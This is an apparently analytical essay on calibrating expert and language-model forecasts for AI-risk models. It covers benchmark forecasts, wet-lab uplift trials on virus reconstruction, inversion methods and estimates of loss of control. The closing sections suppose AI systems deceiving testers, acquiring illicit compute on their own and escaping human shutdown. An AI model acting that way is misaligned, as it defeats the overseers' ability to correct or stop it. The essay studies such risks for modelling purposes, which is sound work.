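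These comparisons show the direction of the errors but are a poor test of calibration. A calibrated group's medians would be too low about half the time, and how far off they should be depends on how uncertain the group was. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The actual figure would fall far outside the range of a forecaster who gave $14–18 billion, but within the range of one who gave $8–35 billion.

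Respondents also forecast OpenAI's ratings of the dangers of its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework, so forecasts for it could not be scored. A company's rating is easy to look up, but it depends on what the company decides to report as well as on what its models can do. Someone building a risk model would do better to ask about test results that an outsider could reproduce.

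Experts also guessed low in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In November and December 2025, it asked for the best score any AI system would get in 2026 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the experts' median was 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. The leap in ability was therefore smaller than the scores suggest. But the experts were asked to forecast the best score, and their 14% was clearly too low.

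### Experiments on uplift

A risk model starts from test scores, but it also needs a harder judgement of how much difference AI makes to the people who use it. In two cases, researchers collected forecasts of that difference before the results were known.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, while economists expected a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even after doing the tasks, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

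*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a later METR finding that AI sped developers up by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. The update also cites an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, in which the average estimate was a factor of 4. One of the update's forecasters settled on 2. The staff survey is weak evidence, because the developers in the first trial badly misjudged their own speed. But the volunteers in the later trial may have had less to gain from AI, so the true factor could well lie between METR's estimate and the survey's.

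The other experiment is more relevant to the risks that worry governments. From June to August 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory materials, minimal instructions and eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and several language models, and the others could use only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 people had predicted about the share of each group that would complete all three tasks:

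| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to five successes among 76 people without language models and four among 77 with them. With so few successes, chance can explain the error in the internet-only forecast. If the true rate had been 12%, a result that low or lower would occur about 9% of the time. Chance cannot explain the error in the forecast for people with language models. At a true rate of 27%, four or fewer successes would occur in about one in a million repeats of the study, and even at the superforecasters' 16%, in only about one in 280. So the forecasters were badly wrong about novices with AI, though not far wrong about those without it. This matters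 because a risk model depends on the difference between the two groups' success rates.

The superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, even though the virologists knew the most about the work. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The result is still a reason to be cautious about choosing a panel by subject knowledge alone.

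Forecasters may have relied too heavily on AI's test results. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. AI also helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices got about 5% of answers right without language models and over 17% with them. The exception was a virology benchmark that required long answers, on which the two groups did about equally well. An expert who had seen only such results would naturally predict a large effect in the laboratory.

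The need for laboratory skills that people learn only by practice seems to explain only part of the gap. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 were more accurate. The participants also did not get everything they could from the models. According to the METR post, 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong.

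*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports no significant difference in the share who completed the workflow (P = 0.759), but Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes signs of modest help with individual tasks, such as fewer attempts and earlier completion. Task-level results matter for models like SaferAI's, which need a probability for each step. A small gain at every step could add up to a useful gain overall, and a trial with nine complete successes would probably not detect it.

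After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the group with language models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. The middle half of their answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, each person counts for 1.3 percentage points, so that range contains only one possible result, five successes. The forecasters had moved close to the 2025 result and to one another, but their agreement is weak evidence about how certain anyone should be. If the 2026 models' better advice carries over to the laboratory, the forecasters may now have guessed too low.

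### Estimates of biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, mixing questions that have answers with questions that may never have any. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4% if companies also adopted safeguards and governments required DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

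The median respondent expected language models to match virologists on the test after 2030. The researchers then gave the test to virologists and found that language models had already passed the virologists' scores. The median forecast was too late by at least several years, and most of the benchmark forecasts erred in the same direction.

The risk estimates are harder to check, because years without an epidemic are weak evidence about rare events. It would take about 190 years without such an epidemic to favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a factor of ten, and the risk is unlikely to stay constant for that long. The effect of AI on the risk is even harder to observe, because it requires comparing the actual world with one in which the models lack these capabilities.

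It is easier to find out what experts would say once the condition came true, and Parry and colleagues' survey provides limited evidence. Their respondents answered after language models had passed the virologists' level, yet the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline. The two results do not contradict each other, because the panels and definitions differed and the first study's 1.5% also assumed other capabilities. But an analyst who put 1.5% into a model as soon as AI passed the test would have used a figure five times the later panel's median.

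The laboratory trial moved the estimates only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently think that such trials are informative about the risk, but that the risk does not rise in proportion to the success rate. Risk models need a figure for how much the risk rises with the success rate, and nobody has a measurement to compare with the one these forecasts imply.

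There is little sign so far that people who are right about the near future can be trusted about distant risks. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. Its AI experts and superforecasters had similar accuracy overall, but the experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, according to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial initially gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, somewhat below the full group's 0.3%, but their individual estimates varied widely.

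Some survey researchers warn against reading their experts' answers as frequencies. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, by late 2030 if current practices continued. Taken literally, that implies an average of at least 1.8 catastrophes from those 18 risks, although one event could count under several of them. Saeri and colleagues reasonably describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and any risk model that uses the percentages should include that caveat.

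### How answers and seed questions go out of date

Some of these errors came from how fast AI changes. METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by more than 40% in the eight weeks that SaferAI's human panel took, and tenfold in a year. The "best current AI system" may therefore be quite a different system by the time anyone uses an answer about it.

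While the 2025 survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7% and the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The organisers updated the reference figures some weeks after the survey opened, but some respondents had already reasoned from the old ones. The revenue figure was out of date from the start because it used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. Epoch AI estimates the correct total for the end of that year was $6.4 billion, not $4.7 billion. Starting from $6.4 billion, respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast about $19 billion, which is closer to the outcome but still far too low.

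Something similar happened in spring 2026, when the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast a stricter version of METR's measure, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the value at the start of the survey as 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected the measure to reach eight hours by 2030. If the measure has since doubled as fast as the ordinary time horizon, it passed eight hours in autumn 2026.

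Long-range questions can also resolve early. In August and September 2025, 277 experts from the same panel (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025) considered whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they gave this a 60% chance by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. Spreading the 60% evenly over the period would put the chance of success by then at about 5%, and many experts presumably expected it to come later. One early success does not show that the panel was miscalibrated, but it points the same way as the benchmark results.

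Forecasters can also overreact to recent news. In January 2026, a METR researcher predicted that the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year would be 24 hours, up from just under five. Within weeks, the researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that these software forecasts already felt much too conservative. By November, METR was reporting horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to the original prediction. The comparison is not exact, because METR had moved to new and harder tasks after AI outgrew the old ones. A question can therefore also go out of date because the test meant to check the forecast no longer works, even if the forecast was sound.

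Rapid progress in AI is a particular problem for seed questions. In most fields, experts can be tested on last year's unpublished or obscure figures, but in AI those figures may describe a different situation. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the index, reported 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models. An expert who could tell in 2025 which of several weak agents was slightly better has not shown any ability to judge jumps of that size.

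In the 2022 tournament, forecasts that assumed nothing would change did well because so many of the questions concerned slow or rare events. An expert who always expects little change would score well on seed questions like these and so get a large weight in the panel, but would badly misjudge AI capabilities. Seed questions for an AI study should concern quantities that change about as fast as the ones the analyst cares about.

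SaferAI partly avoids the problem by asking experts about a specified capability instead of a date. An estimate of how much a system that can solve a given Cybench task would help criminals does not become wrong if such a system arrives early. The estimates can still lose their usefulness, because they don't cover improvements beyond the hardest task in the set, and the best Cybench score had reached 82% by the end of 2025. They also assume certain defences, which change as defenders get AI too.

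The best remedy is probably to use seed questions that will resolve within weeks, and uplift trials are the most relevant source of them. The METR post recommends running these trials about twice a year. They are expensive and slow. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and companies launched four new leading models while it ran. But a trial can answer many questions at once. Parry and colleagues scored their forecasters on 12 questions with known outcomes. An analyst should not count these as 12 independent tests, because someone who expected too much of the language models would probably have missed several of them together.

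### Language models in place of experts

Panels of language models can keep answers up to date more cheaply than human panels. SaferAI already used simulated experts for eight of its nine scenarios, so the quality of their judgements matters as much as that of the human panel. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) is the most thorough test so far. It gave a language model five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and had each role make an estimate and explain it. In the full procedure, another model summarises the arguments without saying which role made them, and the panel answers again.

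Lorenz and Fritz checked some of these estimates against known values. They used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results for 10 to 23 AI agents. They hid one result, showed the panel the others, and asked it to estimate the missing one. With the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Using the average of the other results as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

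Most of this success came from recognising the agents. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true values fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym, another benchmark. Relying on the names is reasonable, since a human expert would also want to know which agent it was. The largest error on CyberGym was for a hidden agent better than any the panel had seen. Risk models mostly need estimates for AI systems better than any that exist, so this failure should count for more than its share of the test.

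Lorenz and Fritz call the estimates well calibrated, by which they mean that the best guesses were not systematically too high or too low. When they grouped the estimates by size, the average estimate in each group was close to the average true success rate. For an inversion, what matters is whether the ranges around those guesses are calibrated, and these did much worse, containing the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn that the ranges are not calibrated confidence intervals. An inversion that treated them as 90% intervals would give parameters with far too little uncertainty.

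Adding more roles does not fix this. In the ransomware scenario, estimates from different roles played by the same model initially differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and by only 0.5 after the roles had seen a summary of one another's arguments. Estimates from different models playing the same role still differed by 4.4 points. Five roles are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between models. That is better than using the final spread, but different models are trained on much of the same text and may share mistakes.

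The quantities that risk models need had no known values, so Lorenz and Fritz compared the panels' estimates with those of human experts. On the question from SaferAI's pilot study, about the chance that criminals would develop malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human group's by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups' estimates differed from each other by 16.6. In the ransomware scenario, both models' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but diverged on the number of criminal groups and attempts, where the humans had also disagreed most. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of ice sheets. For 2050, under strong warming, the models' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise was about 65 mm, compared with 120 mm for the human experts.

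The comparison did expose a flaw in one question. The models' ransom estimates were puzzlingly low. The briefing gave both the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the average payment, $550,000. The models' written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, which gives the average over all victims, while the humans had estimated the payment itself. When the researchers made the wording explicit, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human medians. An analyst could use language models to find ambiguous questions before paying human experts to answer them, even without trusting the models' numbers.

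Testing language models' accuracy by their agreement with human experts is circular. Analysts consult a panel because nobody knows the true value, then judge the models by how well they match that panel. If the experts are wrong, models score well by making the same mistake. In the laboratory trial, a language model that agreed perfectly with the virologists would have predicted that 40% of novices with AI would succeed, nearly eight times the actual share. Language models also learn from what experts have written, so agreement may show only that they have picked up the experts' assumptions. Lorenz and Fritz accept that no such comparison can be final proof, and they treat agreement as supporting evidence. That overstates the value of agreement where the experts have no record of success.

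Forecasts of real events provide a test without this circularity. Language models have improved quickly at these forecasts, and in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that they had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test with regularly updated questions. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human results date from 2024, so the models are being compared with how people performed two years earlier. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the market prices supplied with some of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, in a separate series of contests, professional forecasters beat teams of AI systems in each quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though the difference in one quarter could have been due to chance.

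Language models that forecast elections or prices well might still judge uplift poorly, just as superforecasters with good records in politics misjudged the progress of AI. The direct test would be to have language models forecast the results of the next uplift trials, giving 90% intervals as well as best guesses. This would cost almost nothing compared with the trials. Researchers would have to record the forecasts before anyone knows the results, because a model trained after publication may remember them.

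## Applying inversion to AI-risk models

Searches of preprints and the web up to December 2026 found no published AI-risk study that uses probabilistic inversion. It may have been used under another name, but it is not a standard tool in the field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews five research traditions that AI-risk modellers draw on, from reactor safety to Bayesian networks, and mentions the difficulty of getting well-calibrated parameters from experts. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling by developers of the most advanced AI, but the paper points out that the code does not define the phrase and that researchers have not agreed on a meaning.

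Modellers often set unobservable parameters by judgement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes a model of when AI will automate coding and AI research, acknowledges that only some of its parameter values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Epoch AI held an internal poll about one such parameter, the "slowdown factor" in its Direct Approach model. This is how many times more text human judges would need than an ideal statistical judge to tell whether a person or a computer wrote it. The median was 53.1, and the 15% and 85% quantiles were 9.84 and 290. Few people can have any experience of such a ratio. An analyst could instead ask how many pages skilled readers would need to recognise a particular AI system's writing, then divide the answer by the number of pages calculated for an ideal judge. An experiment could settle how many pages the readers need.

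### Research speed with less compute and more labour

Forecasters disagree about how much faster AI would progress if AI systems did the research. Such systems could supply far more labour, but researchers also need computing power, or compute, to run experiments. A common formula for the combined effect is

Y = [0.5·Kʳ + 0.5·Lʳ]^(1/r)

Y is the speed of research, K is compute and L is labour, whether from people or AI systems. All three are measured relative to today, so they start at 1. The parameter r describes how well compute and labour can replace each other. If r is a large negative number, the scarcer of the two limits the speed of research. As r approaches zero, the formula becomes √(K·L), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form, and extra labour can always make up for missing compute. Nobody can measure r directly, because it has no meaning without the formula.

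The following inversion is an illustration with invented answers. The analyst asks an expert to imagine two similar groups of AI researchers, one with its usual compute and one with a tenth of it, and to estimate how fast the second group would progress compared with the first. An AI company could run this experiment. Each answer corresponds to one value of r, which the analyst can use to predict what would happen with a thousand times the labour and today's compute:

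| r | Pace with a tenth of the compute | Speed-up with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 14% | 1.4 |
| −1 | 18% | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | 23% | 3.8 |
| −0.2 | 28% | 10 |
| 0 | 32% | 32 |

The pace and the speed-up both increase with r, so quantiles for the pace convert exactly into quantiles for the speed-up. If the expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the pace are 14%, 23% and 32%, those for the speed-up are 1.4, 3.8 and 32. If the formula holds with the same r from a tenth of the compute to a thousand times the labour, the true speed-up is inside its interval whenever the true pace is inside the expert's, so the speed-up intervals are as well calibrated as the expert's.

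Inversion does not preserve the informativeness of the expert's interval. The top of the expert's interval is 2.2 times the bottom, but the top of the predicted interval is 22 times the bottom. An expert who rounds 28% up to 30% raises the predicted speed-up from 11 to 20.

The formula also cannot fit some answers. With a tenth of the compute, it never predicts a research pace below 10% of its original level, so no value of r can represent an expert who thinks research would almost stop below some minimum amount of compute.

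Published work contains answers to similar questions. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers, who expected compute to be a bottleneck. Its summary is that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster with abundant AI labour. If "abundant" means practically unlimited, the formula gives a speed-up of 2^(−1/r) for negative r, so r is −1 for a speed-up of 2 and about −0.23 for a speed-up of 20. With a tenth of the compute, these values predict 18% and 27% of the current pace, respectively.

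The AI Futures Model comes closer to inversion. Its makers estimated what would happen if human researchers had ten times the compute or unlimited coding labour, and used those estimates to set the parameters of a similar formula. Their 90% interval for the speed-up with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201. In the simpler formula here, that range corresponds roughly to a pace of 18% to 29% of normal with a tenth of the compute. The match is only rough because their model has more parts. Two experts who disagree by a factor of 100 about unlimited labour might therefore differ by only 11 percentage points when asked about a compute shortage. A question about ten times the labour would distinguish their views better, if they know enough to answer it.

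The results also depend on the weights of 0.5, which the analyst chose. Answers from researchers surveyed for *AI 2027* imply a compute exponent of about 0.43, so a fivefold cut in compute would halve the pace. A Cobb-Douglas formula with a weight of 0.43 on compute and 0.57 on labour fits these answers and predicts a speed-up of 51 with a thousand times the labour. The formula with equal weights also fits them if r is about 0.35, but it predicts a speed-up of about 180. The analyst could distinguish the two formulas by asking about the pace with a tenth of the labour and unchanged compute. The Cobb-Douglas formula predicts 27% of the original pace, and the equal-weights formula predicts 40%.

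Some modellers simply assume a value for r. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the Cobb-Douglas form for labour and compute, which sets r to zero with no uncertainty. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) considered both forms when it tried to infer the increase in the value they produced from the increase in the code they wrote. The result depends on whether extra code can make up for a lack of thinking, writing and experiments. If code output rose eightfold while everything else stayed the same, and the two had equal weight, the total would rise by a factor of 2.8 with r at zero and 1.8 with r at −1.

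One value of r probably does not hold over the whole range. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs less compute, a shift its model leaves out. Forethought's interviewees likewise mentioned smaller experiments and better experimental design. A group that loses nine-tenths of its compute overnight has little time for such changes. Even if an expert judged that group's first month perfectly, the resulting r would understate the long-run effect of abundant labour. The analyst should therefore state in the question how long the shortage lasts, and ask about more than one period.

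### Attempts and successes

As a second example, suppose a model of attacks multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the success rate. Victims notice successful attacks, so experts may know the number of successes fairly well, but few failed attempts reach any public record. If the experts' median is 100 successful attacks a year, 1,000 attempts at a 10% success rate and 10,000 attempts at 1% fit equally well. If AI then raises the success rate to 20% and the number of attempts stays the same, there would be 200 successful attacks a year in the first case and 2,000 in the second.

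Knowing the total more precisely does not help. Suppose the experts are certain that it is 100. One analyst starts with success rates from 0.5% to 20%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and an equally broad distribution for the number of attempts. After the inversion, the analyst's median for the new total is about 630, with a 90% interval from 120 to 3,300. Another analyst starts with success rates from 5% to 20% and gets a median of 200, with an interval from about 110 to 370. Both reproduce the experts' answer exactly, and the difference comes entirely from their starting distributions.

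If AI doubled the success rate, the total would be 200 in both cases, so the analyst would not need to know the number of attempts. Whether the experts' answers are sufficient depends on what the analyst wants to predict.

If the new success rate is 20%, the best additional question is about the number of attempts, since a fifth of them would succeed. If nobody can count attempts, the analyst could ask what share of recorded attempts succeed at companies that monitor their networks closely. This works only if those companies are typical or the analyst can correct for the difference.

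Suppose the experts' median for the current total is 100, with a 90% interval of 50 to 200, and their median for the current success rate is 5%, with a 90% interval of 2.5% to 10%. The median for the new total is then 400. If both distributions are normal on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the new total runs from 150 to 1,070. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it runs from 260 to 620. A positive correlation narrows the interval because the prediction depends on the total divided by the success rate, so errors in the same direction partly cancel. The errors might well be correlated, for example if the experts are unsure how serious an incident has to be to count as a success.

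### A design for a real panel

An analyst planning a panel should start with the prediction somebody needs and work back to the questions. Cooke and Goossens consider it essential to develop and test the inversion before settling on the questions. One test is to choose parameter values, calculate the answers a perfectly informed expert would give, and check whether the inversion recovers those values. For the attack model, the inversion would produce many combinations of attempts and success rate that fit the answers, so the analyst would learn, before consulting any experts, that another question was necessary.

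Trials or incident records should be able to settle the questions soon. For a model of how AI helps attackers, a panel meeting in early 2027 might answer these:

| Question | What would settle it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Of 100 security students with a named AI system, how many will break into a test network within a week? | A randomised trial | Inversion |
| Of 100 similar students without it, how many will? | The same trial | Inversion |
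| Of 1,000 attempts on closely monitored company networks between April and June, how many will succeed? | Security firms' records | Inversion |
| How many victims will ransomware groups name online between April and June? | The groups' websites | Inversion |
| How many of every 1,000 insured companies will claim for ransomware between July and December? | Insurers' records | Held back as a test |

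The trial uses students rather than criminals, so the model needs another parameter for how much of the trial's effect carries over to real attacks. No question in the table measures this parameter directly, but the insurance question partly tests it, because that question concerns real attacks at a time when criminals will presumably have similar AI systems.

Each condition needs a date and a clear test. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from hypothetical evaluation results. One question was how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. This question has a date and a threshold, but to score the answers, an analyst would also have to specify which tests count as matching top researchers and how to measure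 the rate of progress. Nobody can score an answer if its condition never comes true, so a panel should use more than one condition.

Small differences in wording can change what an answer means. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI, it mainly asked how much more value they created with AI, not how much longer their tasks would have taken without it. The answers can differ if people take on different tasks with AI. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour, when building it by hand would have taken days and not been worth the trouble. Entering the time saved into a model as research speed would overstate the benefit. Cooke and Goossens recommend a dry run with one or two people from the field, who could catch such problems.

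Cooke and Goossens advise using at least four experts per subject, and preferably about eight, with different employers and different sources of knowledge. The analyst asks a few specialists to name other knowledgeable people, then asks those people the same question, until no new names appear. Each expert answers in an individual session of at most four hours and gives written reasons. With 15 seed questions and ten others, experts have just under ten minutes per question, so the model must be small or they must prepare in advance.

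For this panel, the seed questions could include some on the results of a finished but unpublished trial and some on last month's figures from several security firms. The questions should not all concern one AI release.

The analyst must also find out how the answers depend on one another. Cooke and Goossens suggest listing the unknown factors that could affect each answer and looking for any that appear on more than one list. If an uncertain event would switch some process on or off, they have the expert give a separate distribution for each case, along with the probability of the event. An example is the developer publishing the AI system's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy without safeguards. For a shared factor with a gradual effect, such as how carefully companies install security updates, they have the expert answer a question about medians like the one in the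 loss model.

Cooke and Goossens use each expert's answer to that question to calculate that expert's probability for the panel's combined medians, then average those probabilities. The analyst cannot average the answers themselves, because each expert has different medians.

The analyst should run the inversion from several starting distributions, including some that people with opposing views would choose. If the prediction hardly changes, the experts' answers determine it fairly well. If it changes as much as it did in the example with 100 attacks, the analyst should report the whole range and look for another question. Repeating the analysis with one expert left out each time shows whether the result depends on one person. Cooke and Goossens regard a result as robust if the changes from leaving experts out are smaller than the differences among the experts.

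Finally, the analyst checks whether the model's predictions match the experts' answers to the questions held back from the inversion. Once the actual outcomes are known, the analyst can compare the predictions with those too. The held-back questions must be ones for which plausible parameter values give different predictions. In the research example, values of r of −1 and 0 predict a pace of 67% and 71% with half the compute, so few answers would distinguish between them. With ten times the labour, they predict speed-ups of 1.8 and 3.2. The question about labour is therefore a much better test, and it is also closer to what the analyst wants to know.

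A few held-back results can reveal only large errors, so the analyst would need to repeat the exercise with new questions. This is practical for ransomware and laboratory trials but not for catastrophes.

### When no observable fixes the parameter

Loss of control, meaning that people permanently lose the ability to correct or shut down powerful AI systems, is the hardest case for inversion. Let q be its probability. If the model's predictions about tests and incidents don't depend on q, and q is independent of the other parameters in the starting distribution, inversion returns the analyst's starting distribution for q unchanged, no matter how many questions the experts answer or how well calibrated they are. The analyst can add an equation that links q to something observable, such as how often AI systems deceive their testers, but the strength of that link is another parameter that nobody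 has measured.

Economists call a quantity partially identified if even unlimited data of a given kind would narrow it only to a range. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* applies this idea to catastrophes from AI. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% under one theory and 1% under another, and both predict everything that has happened so far equally well. By Bayes' rule, observations multiply the odds between two theories by the ratio of the observations' probabilities under each theory. Here that ratio is 1, so the odds never change. Someone who starts with equal weight on the two theories keeps a 25.5% probability of catastrophe, and someone who starts with 10% on the first theory keeps a probability of 5.9%.

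The essay goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave these opinions unchanged. A theory that gives a 10% chance of catastrophe every year gives only a 12% chance of 20 years without one, so 20 safe years would count heavily against it. The claim does hold for theories on which the danger begins only once AI reaches some level it has not yet reached, and many worries about loss of control are of this kind.

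New evidence may not bring people's estimates closer together either, because they can read it in opposite ways. In the essay's example, an AI system finds a large number of unknown software flaws. One person concludes that AI is outrunning human control and raises their estimate of the risk. Another expects the shock to lead to regulation and lowers theirs. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises a different problem, which is how to choose the past events to compare AI with. Estimates of car accidents might vary by 20% depending on the data an insurer uses, but catastrophes from AI have no obviously correct comparison, so the choice comes down to intuition.

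Permanent loss of control is also not observable, even in the broad Delft sense, because no finite observation can rule out that people will recover control later. An analyst can avoid this problem by asking about a particular time, such as whether any government can shut down a named class of AI systems in 2040. But that is a different question, and some people will think it doesn't capture what they fear.

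The essay's remedy is for people with rival theories to agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing resources on its own, and on how they would change their estimates if it happened. Suppose a panel gives this event a 4% chance by 2030, and everyone accepts that loss of control by then would require it. The risk of loss of control by 2030 is then at most 4%. If the panel members' estimates of the risk after such an event range from 1% to 50%, the overall risk ranges from 0.04% to 2%. Forecasters can build a track record for estimates like the 4% by predicting smaller and more frequent incidents of the same type, but the estimates of 1% to 50% will remain a matter of opinion for much longer.

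### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Since the observable evidence gives only a range for q, some researchers think experts should not reduce that range to a single number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die that has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. At most four sides have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. A person asked for one probability might say 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have stars, but this would leave out how much is unknown.

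For AI risk, Lohn proposes three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). An expert who gives a 25% chance of extinction could think that the evidence is mostly against it (C = 0.25, N = 0.75, I = 0) or that there is hardly any evidence (C = 0.001, N = 0.003, I = 0.996).

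A policymaker might pay for research in the second case but not in the first. The distinction also lets experts report that nothing they know determines q. But the probability depends on how ignorance is converted. Dividing the second expert's ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 49.9% instead of 25%.

Combining experts' judgements requires more choices. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule puts both Belief and Plausibility at 4.2%. Yager's rule, which counts disagreement as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is unlikely if they have read the same papers. Lohn acknowledges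 that the rules can give strange and varied results.

Lohn also accepts that these numbers might be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, but argues that the main purpose is clearer communication. That is a fair defence, but it means Belief and Plausibility do not solve the calibration problem. A range from 3% to 32% is hard to prove wrong for an event that can happen only once, and a range from 0% to 100% is impossible to prove wrong. Lohn also makes a more modest suggestion that is easier to accept, which is that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event.

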